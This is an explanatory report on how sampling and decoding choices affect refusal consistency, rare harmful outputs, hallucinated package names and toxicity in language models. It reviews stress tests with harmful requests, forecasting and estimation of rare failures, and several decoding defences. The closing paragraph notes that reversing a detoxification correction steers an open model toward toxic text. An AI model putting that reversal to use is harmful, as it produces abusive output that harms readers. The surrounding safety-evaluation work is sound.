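An average rate doesn't show whether a model responds consistently to the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

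A request "flips" at a given temperature if its five answers don't all get the same label. The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

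Flip rates can make models look more erratic than they are. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time and complies otherwise has a 41% chance of both refusing and complying within five answers. Some flips were also between a refusal and partial help. Over 20 answers, 24.9% of requests flipped on average, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal.

The flips at temperature 0 came from rounding differences and from the judge. Rounding differences can make greedy decoding vary between runs. Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%. The judge probably ran at its default temperature of 1.0, and it labeled the answers inconsistently for nine of the 154 requests on which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers.

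Answers became less consistent as the temperature rose, but not more harmful on average. Full compliance was lowest at $T=1$, at 3.0%. Larsen's other figures imply an average of about 6% over all temperatures, so the other three settings must have averaged about 7%. Larsen suggests that answers at $T=1$ may have been too incoherent to help anyone. This is possible, but post-trained models normally write clearly at 1.0, which is a common default. Someone needs to repeat the experiment before developers treat a higher temperature as safer.

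Safety tests often use one answer per request. For Llama, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of its group of five answers to the same request 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at $T=1$. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. The majority label is suitable for measuring a model's usual behaviour, but it can hide the failures that matter most. If a model refuses a dangerous request four times and answers it once, the majority label is still "refusal".

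### When the first words settle the answer

Refusals and helpful answers often diverge within the first few words. A response that opens with "I can't help with that" usually goes on to explain why or offer an alternative, while one that opens with "Here are the steps" goes on to list them. As with the snowballing answers about prime numbers, later text tends to stay consistent with the opening, so a single token sampled early can determine the rest of the response.

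Suppose, as a simplification, that the first token decides everything and that only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a full answer. If the model complies with probability $c$ at $T=1$, its probability of complying at another temperature, $c_T$, satisfies

$$\frac{c_T}{1-c_T}=\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

The chance that two answers at $T=1$ differ is $2c(1-c)$. The table shows the results for four invented requests.

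| Complies at $T=1$ | Complies at $T=0.5$ | Complies at $T=2$ | Two answers differ at $T=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 75% | 18% |

Answers to borderline requests vary most because the model gives similar probabilities to starting with a refusal and starting to comply, so sampling can produce either. When one opening is much more probable, the model nearly always uses it.

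Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces compliance with the 10% request and increases compliance with the 90% request by the same amount, so the average hides the effect, as it did for the two groups of factual questions. For a request that the model firmly refuses, such as the first one, the change is small in percentage points but large as a ratio. The model complies with that request about 31 times as often at $T=2$ as at $T=1$.

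Larsen's results fit this pattern. Answers to copyright requests varied most. For 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 80% of the answers shared a label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The models gave full answers to 45.9% of the copyright requests, close to the even split at which variation is greatest. Larsen suggests that the models' training left it unclear whether reproducing protected text counts as harm.

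The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and the percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable requests, but none of the paper's totals for a single model exceeds about 125. Much of the instability also involves requests that are not dangerous in the ordinary sense, such as requests for song lyrics rather than for help making a weapon.

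Larsen also found that, within each model, requests with higher compliance rates had less stable answers. This partly results from how stability is measured. The models refuse most of these requests, so a higher compliance rate usually means a more even split between compliance and refusal.

The first-token calculation is incomplete because a model can begin to help and then stop, or apologise and help anyway. A reasoning model also writes a long passage before its answer, and any token sampled there could change the outcome. Reasoning made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' tests, which shows how much this earlier text can matter.

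### One answer in 10,000

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time. A single user is very unlikely to see one, but the risk adds up over many answers, as it does over the tokens of a long text. If the risk is independent for each answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% in 1,000 answers, 63% in 10,000 ($1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}$), and over 99.99% in 100,000. A large service can therefore be almost certain to give a harmful answer even if the rate per answer is very low.

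The same calculation shows that a test with no failures can't rule out a low failure rate. A model with a failure rate of 0.01% will produce no failures in about 90% of tests of 1,000 answers. A model with a rate of 0.3%, 30 times as high, will still produce none in one such test out of 20.

In Larsen's experiment, the risk of a fully compliant answer was concentrated in a minority of requests. About 6% of all answers complied fully. If every request had carried that risk, about 71% of the combinations of request and model would have produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 tries. The actual share was 13% (454 of 3,504).

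Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula that allows for this. If request $i$ produces a harmful answer with probability $p_i$, and the model answers each of $n$ requests once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of the 10,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the formula again gives a 63% chance of at least one. If one request always produces a harmful answer and the other 9,999 never do, the average is still 0.01%, but the chance of at least one is 100%. For a fixed set of requests with a given average risk, uneven risk can only raise this chance.

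Temperature could matter more for rare failures than the averages suggest. In the two-token calculation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of failure per answer from one in 10,000 to about one in 100 million. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 answers falls from 63% to 0.01%. Real refusals depend on more than one token, so the actual benefit is unknown. Larsen's experiment could not have measured this benefit because five answers at each temperature are far too few to detect such a small risk.

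### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, point out that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. For each test request, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether the request caused a failure.

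One way to measure how often a model gives harmful answers is to sample many answers to the same request and count the harmful ones. Another way, which takes less compute, is to choose one harmful answer in advance and multiply its token probabilities to get its overall probability. This takes a single pass through the model, even if the probability is one in a billion. But the result covers only that exact wording and leaves out other answers that would be just as harmful.

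They then use the riskiest test requests to forecast how risky the worst request in a larger set will be. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, they found that it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ are fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. As an invented example, suppose the logarithm is −12 for the riskiest request in 100 and −9 for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies the logarithm by 0.75.

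| Number of requests | $\ln Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | −9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | −6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | −5.06 | 0.63% |

The first two rows could come from testing, and the last two are forecasts. A test with one answer per request would probably have found no failures in the first 1,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

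These forecasts assume that the public will send the same kinds of requests the developer tested. They are also sensitive to chance because they depend on only ten test results. An elicitation probability applies to one decoding setting, so a developer who raises the temperature would need to measure the probabilities again.

Greedy decoding doesn't eliminate toxic and dangerous answers, because the requests vary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this source of risk in very small models at temperature 0. They generated random inputs and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. To establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. They then tested several estimation methods with only 65,536 runs,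 too few for plain sampling to be useful.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which tests more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for their overrepresentation. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, each failure on $x$ counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1.

Suppose a harmful answer occurs only when a request contains a certain word, which appears in one request in a million. A tester puts the word in half of 1,000 test requests, and 150 of these produce the harmful answer. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, and the estimated rate is

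$$\frac{150\times 0.000002}{1{,}000}=0.0000003$$

This is three in ten million. With ordinary requests, a tester would need over three million on average to see a single failure.

Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values or logits and extrapolating into its tail. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but the better of its two versions clearly improved on plain sampling. It also doesn't need an example of the failure, whereas importance sampling may give an estimate of zero if the inputs that cause the failure are too hard to find.

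Their experiments covered single-token outputs from models with one to four layers (today's large models have dozens). A dangerous answer usually has many tokens and can take many forms, so extending these methods to a real assistant remains an open problem.

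## Decoding methods designed to reduce false or harmful text, and who can use them

Temperature and truncation use only the next token's probabilities, so they treat an unlikely truth and an equally unlikely falsehood alike. Researchers have tried giving the sampler more information, such as a prediction of where a random draw would be harmful, a second set of scores to compare, or a list of permitted names. Most of these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which users of a commercial chatbot rarely have.

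### A top-p that shrinks within each sentence

Factual-nucleus sampling starts every sentence with an ordinary top-p threshold and lowers it after each token:

$$p_t=\max\left(\omega,\ p\,\lambda^{t-1}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that sets how fast the threshold falls, and $\omega$ is the threshold's minimum. The reasoning is that a sentence can begin in many ways, but its later words have to fit what the earlier ones state. With $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, the threshold is 0.90 for the first token, 0.66 for the fourth, 0.53 for the sixth and 0.35 for the tenth. It stays at 0.30 from the twelfth token until the next sentence begins, when it resets to 0.90.

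In the first four-token example, where the right answer has a probability of 0.70, the error rate is 22% if the answer comes first in the sentence and zero from the fourth position on. In the second example, where a wrong answer has a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.35, the error rate rises from 61% at the first position to 100% from the sixth on. Late in a sentence, the method therefore prevents errors that come from sampling less likely tokens, but makes an error certain when the most likely token is wrong.

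It also depends on where in the sentence the facts appear. In "The treaty was signed in 1874", the date comes at the end, where the threshold is low, but in "In 1874, the two countries signed a treaty", it comes near the start, where sampling is almost as loose as usual. The text should also become less varied, because the sampler chooses each token in the second half of a long sentence from only a few top candidates.

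### Sampling only where it does little damage

Position is a crude guide to risk, so Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, trained a classifier to predict the risk directly. Their method, selective sampling, uses greedy decoding at risky tokens and a higher temperature elsewhere. They define the risk of sampling after a text $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x)=R(x)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[R(x,v)\right]$$

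$R$ is 1 if greedy decoding from that point leads to the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is the average result when the sampler draws the next token $v$ at random and greedy decoding completes the text. In one school mathematics problem, the model had written "So the cleats cost". Continuing with 20, the greedy choice, led to the correct total of 115, while continuing with 30 led to 105. If the sampler had a 30% chance of drawing a damaging token like that one, the risk at that point would be 0.3.

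To train the classifier, the researchers took correct solutions from greedy decoding, substituted several likely alternative tokens at each position, and let greedy decoding finish each version. The classifier predicts from the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute from the text so far, which can contain information that the probabilities lack. For example, two tokens with similar probabilities may be two good ways to phrase a sentence or two guesses at a number, and sampling is risky only when they are guesses.

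Troshin and colleagues tested selective sampling on three sets of mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, drawing 25 solutions per problem and measuring accuracy and the variety of the correct solutions. At temperatures up to 0.5, it was little better than min-p, but at higher temperatures it offered a better balance between accuracy and variety. The method adds almost no delay, though training needs problems with answers that software can check. It suits a developer who wants many different correct solutions, but one who needs only a single correct answer can keep the temperature low instead.

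Because of how risk is defined, the method does not address errors that greedy decoding itself makes. If greedy decoding is heading for a wrong answer, $R(x)$ is zero, so the risk is zero or negative and sampling could help but not hurt. The researchers trained the classifier only on solutions that greedy decoding got right, so it had no examples of this situation.

### Comparing early and late layers

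Contrastive methods can change which token ranks first, which temperature and truncation cannot do. The basic version, contrastive decoding, compares a large model with a small one and favours tokens that the large model rates much more highly. DoLa makes a similar comparison inside a single model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and software can compute next-token probabilities from an early layer as well as from the last one. In its simplest form, DoLa scores each token by

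$$\text{score}(v)=\ln P_{\text{late}}(v)-\ln P_{\text{early}}(v)$$

In an invented example, the early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.10 as the capital of Australia, and the last layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Greedy decoding would pick "Sydney". DoLa picks "Canberra" because its probability grew fourfold between the layers, for a score of 1.39, while that of "Sydney" grew by half, for a score of 0.41.

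DoLa's subtraction works if early layers mostly reflect which words commonly appear together and later layers add facts. If the later layers add a myth, the subtraction strengthens it. The score can also favour absurd tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 scores 4.6, so DoLa first has to exclude tokens that are far less likely than the most likely token.

### Subtracting a toxic model

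Subtraction can also steer a model away from a style of writing. DExperts uses two extra models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text, and adjusts the main model's logits by the difference between them:

$$z(v)=z_{\text{main}}(v)+\alpha\left[z_{\text{non-toxic}}(v)-z_{\text{toxic}}(v)\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. DetoxiGen, which Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, proposed, needs only the toxic model and works with probabilities instead of logits:

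$$P(v)=P_{\text{main}}(v)+\alpha\left[P_{\text{main}}(v)-P_{\text{toxic}}(v)\right]$$

It applies this formula to the tokens that top-p keeps, replaces results below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An invented example with three candidate words, given in percentages, shows the effect of the weight.

| Word | Main model | Toxic model | Result, $\alpha=1$ | Result, $\alpha=5$ |
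| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "neighbour" | 50 | 25 | 65 | 56 |
| "man" | 30 | 20 | 35 | 44 |
| "idiot" | 20 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The insult is already gone at $\alpha=1$, so raising the weight to 5 only distorts the choice between the harmless words. At a very high weight, every word with a higher probability under the main model than under the toxic model reaches the upper limit of 1, and all of these words become equally likely, including awkward ones.

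Niu and colleagues measured this drawback on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations, and the perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less natural.

| $\alpha$ | GPT-2 Large, toxic | GPT-2 Large, perplexity | Llama-2 7B, toxic | Llama-2 7B, perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17.2% | 22.5 | 16.0% | 19.9 |
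| 3 | 14.6% | 24.7 | 10.8% | 21.2 |
| 5 | 11.5% | 26.7 | 10.4% | 22.3 |
| 7 | 12.1% | 28.2 | 10.6% | 23.1 |
| 9 | 10.8% | 29.6 | 9.7% | 23.9 |

Beyond a weight of 5, perplexity keeps rising while toxicity barely falls, so the researchers chose 5. They then ran a larger test on 10,000 non-toxic openings. GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text for 52.0% of them without a correction, 12.8% with DExperts and 11.5% with DetoxiGen. DetoxiGen's main advantage over DExperts was fluency, with a perplexity of 27.5 compared with 32.4 for DExperts and 25.5 for the uncorrected model.

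This reduction is far larger than any achieved by changing temperature or truncation in the older base models. DetoxiGen needs little extra memory because its toxic model is the main model with 100 trainable "virtual tokens" added in front of the prompt. However, the model processes every token twice, once with the virtual tokens and once without. Detoxification worked best when both models were the same size, so a developer can't save much computation by pairing a large model with a small toxic one.

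The toxic model learned from about 160,000 online comments that people had marked as toxic, so it represents a way of speaking. Subtracting its predictions would do little to prevent calm, polite instructions for making a weapon, which look nothing like those comments. The toxicity scores came from the Perspective API, so its errors affect them too.

### Comparing the methods on invented packages

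Besides greedy decoding, Djire and colleagues tested six defences on their package-recommendation tasks. Three were contrastive: contrastive decoding, DoLa, and active layer-contrastive decoding, a version of DoLa that compares layers only at some tokens. The fourth, nudging, takes the next token from another model in the same family whenever the main model gives its top token a probability below 0.4. The last two work outside the sampler. In self-refinement, the model checks and revises its own answer up to five times, and retrieval adds entries from the package registry to the prompt.

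The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over four programming languages. The last column leaves out the two DeepSeek-Coder models, whose results got much worse with several of the methods.

| Method | All eight models | Without DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling at $T=1$ | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8 | 23.7 |
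| DoLa | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| Active layer-contrastive | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| Nudging | 26.5 | 17.1 |
| Self-refinement | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| Retrieval | 18.1 | 17.3 |

With DoLa, the DeepSeek models invented 54% to 91% of the packages they named, depending on the model and language. In the other six models, all three contrastive methods beat sampling, but none beat greedy decoding, which is simpler and takes less compute. The researchers used one configuration of each method for every model, including the same choice of early layers and a repetition penalty for DoLa. DoLa might have done better with tuning, but developers can't expect fewer invented names just from switching it on.

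Nudging has the lowest rate in the last column, partly because the models recommended far fewer packages with it. For Python, the eight models recommended 17,628 packages with nudging, 47,796 with greedy decoding and 79,965 with sampling. Nudging also introduced syntax errors when the models wrote whole programs, including in 29% of the Rust programs from the larger DeepSeek model. The paper's conclusion recommends nudging as a promising lightweight method, but its detailed results favour greedy decoding, whose recommendations were also the most relevant to the task.

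Retrieval had the lowest overall rate because it supplies information that the model lacks. But in JavaScript, the average rate rose from 23% with sampling to 36% with retrieval. The researchers suspect a problem with how their system searched the JavaScript registry.

All the methods did much worse when the user's prompt already contained an invented package name. For Mistral 7B, the most reliable model under ordinary sampling, the share of packages that were invented rose from 8–25%, depending on the language, to 47–77%. Retrieval or self-refinement had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The other methods use the model's own scores, and a name in the prompt tends to score highly whether or not the package exists.

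### Allowing only registered names

Since every valid package name is on a list, a decoder can block any other name. *PackMonitor* does this only once the model begins writing an installation command. It checks each candidate token against 706,618 names from PyPI and sets the token's probability to zero if adding it would rule out every registered name. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry on the list.

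The researchers tested the method on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 automatically generated requests for each. It reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Generation took 7% to 28% longer, adding at most 0.6 seconds per answer. Keeping the delay this short depends on preparing the list in advance, because building the data structure takes over four seconds, while loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

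A rate of zero is expected when the decoder and the test use the same list, and it doesn't show whether the permitted name is the right one. In the paper's example, a model recommends "google-protobuf", which is not on the list, to someone who needs Google's Protocol Buffers. Suppose the model has already written "google-" and gives "protobuf" a probability of 80%, "cloud" 15% and "auth" 5% (invented numbers). Blocking "protobuf" raises "cloud" to 75% and "auth" to 25%. The sampler can't delete "google-", so the command installs a real package that the user doesn't need.

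The researchers did not measure how often this happens. Scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, stayed exactly the same, but its tasks involve writing short functions and rarely require an installation command. The method covers only Python's "pip install" commands in a chat, so it would not catch an invented name in an import statement or a separate list of requirements.

### Trying again after an invented name

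A program can also check a model's finished answer and ask for another if it finds a problem. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built an agent that does this for Python code. It looks up each package on PyPI, then uses a classifier to judge whether the ones that exist look suspicious. If it flags a name, the agent asks the same model again at a higher temperature, following the sequence 0.7, 1.0, 1.2. If the second attempt also fails, it switches to a larger model.

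The researchers gave the agent 300 requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented names. Llama 3.1 8B's code passed the check on the first attempt for 186 of the 300. The retry fixed 28 of the other 114, and the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, fixed 14 more, so 76% of the requests ended with code that passed.

Both attempts failed on 29% of the requests, because some requests lead to an invented name almost every time. If each attempt had failed independently at the first attempt's rate of 38%, both would have failed on 14%. The larger model often invented the same names as the smaller one, perhaps because both belong to the Llama family. Raj and Sahu suggest using a fallback model from a different family but didn't test this.

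They also didn't test a retry at the original temperature, so the higher temperature may have contributed nothing. Many of the invented names that Spracklen and colleagues collected never appeared again when the same prompt was rerun, which suggests that a retry at the original temperature would also have fixed some of these cases. A higher temperature makes new invented names more likely, which is acceptable here only because the agent checks every answer.

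About half of the names that the agent flagged were already on PyPI, so *PackMonitor* would have allowed them. One was "pil", which resembles the name of the real package Pillow. But Raj and Sahu did not inspect all these packages, and some may be small, legitimate projects. Their classifier relies mostly on whether a package links to GitHub and on its number of maintainers, which PyPI often doesn't publish. This is good evidence that checking whether a package exists isn't enough, but weak evidence about how many of the names are dangerous.

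### Using disagreement to flag errors

Most false statements can't be checked against a registry. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, looks for signs of guessing instead. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If $P(c)$ is the share of the probability in group $c$, then

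$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

Semantic entropy is zero if ten answers all agree, 1.03 if they split five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the semantic entropy was 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. A system can withhold an answer or consult a source when the value is high.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can phrase a fact it knows in many ways. Ordinary entropy over the exact wording would then be high, wrongly suggesting that the model is unsure of the fact. The method requires extra sampling and comparing the answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and another language model usually has to check whether the two answers in a pair mean the same thing.

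The method misses errors that the model repeats. If a model gives a false answer with a probability of 0.95, all ten samples will agree on it 60% of the time, and in those cases the semantic entropy will be zero. A true answer with the same probability gives the same result. This explains why agreement between samples was barely better than guessing at detecting the confident errors that Huang and colleagues collected from post-trained models.

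Temperature also affects the measurement. Near temperature 0, all the samples agree whether or not the answer is true. A higher temperature makes some repeated errors vary between samples, but it also makes correct answers vary, so true and false answers may be no easier to tell apart.

### Who can still change the settings

Anthropic has gradually given its customers less control over decoding. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), it lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. This removes up to another 0.9% of the probability at each step, or up to four or five draws in a 500-token answer. Customers could still change the value back. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting requests that set both temperature and top-p.

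Later models are more restrictive. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, can also return this error. In August 2026, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the message functions in its Python library. The launch entries for Fable 5 and Opus 5 don't mention the settings, so the notes confirm the restriction for only some recent Claude models.

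The entries announcing the restriction include no reason for it. One possible reason is to preserve Anthropic's watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies AI-generated text. According to an entry from November 2026, text from the older Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the customer changes the sampling settings.

Rules like these differ between models and change often, so customers of OpenAI and Google need to check the documentation for the exact model they use.

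The table shows which methods remain possible when a provider returns only text and fixes the sampler.

| Method | What it needs | Possible with a fixed sampler? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low temperature, truncation | Sampling settings | No |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | Control of top-p at every token | No |
| Selective sampling, DoLa | Hidden states or layers | No |
| DExperts, DetoxiGen | All next-token scores, plus a toxic model | No |
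| PackMonitor | The ability to block tokens | Only if the provider offers it |
| Retrying after a failed check | Finished answers | Yes, at the default temperature |
| Semantic entropy | Several finished answers | Yes |

Some providers offer a limited form of constrained decoding. Anthropic's structured outputs, for example, guarantee that an answer follows a format the customer defines. A company with 50 approved packages might be able to list them in that format, but a registry with 700,000 names would probably be too long.

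Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use every method in the table. For example, Troshin and colleagues built selective sampling into vLLM, a free program for running such models. Someone who rents an open model from a hosting company may have fewer options. Raj and Sahu could change the temperature of the Llama models they used through a hosting service, but methods that need hidden states won't work with a service that returns only text.

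People who want harmful output have the same freedom. Niu and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of their correction steers a model's output towards the style it would otherwise avoid. If the formula uses a toxic model, this reversal would make the output more toxic. The developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent this.
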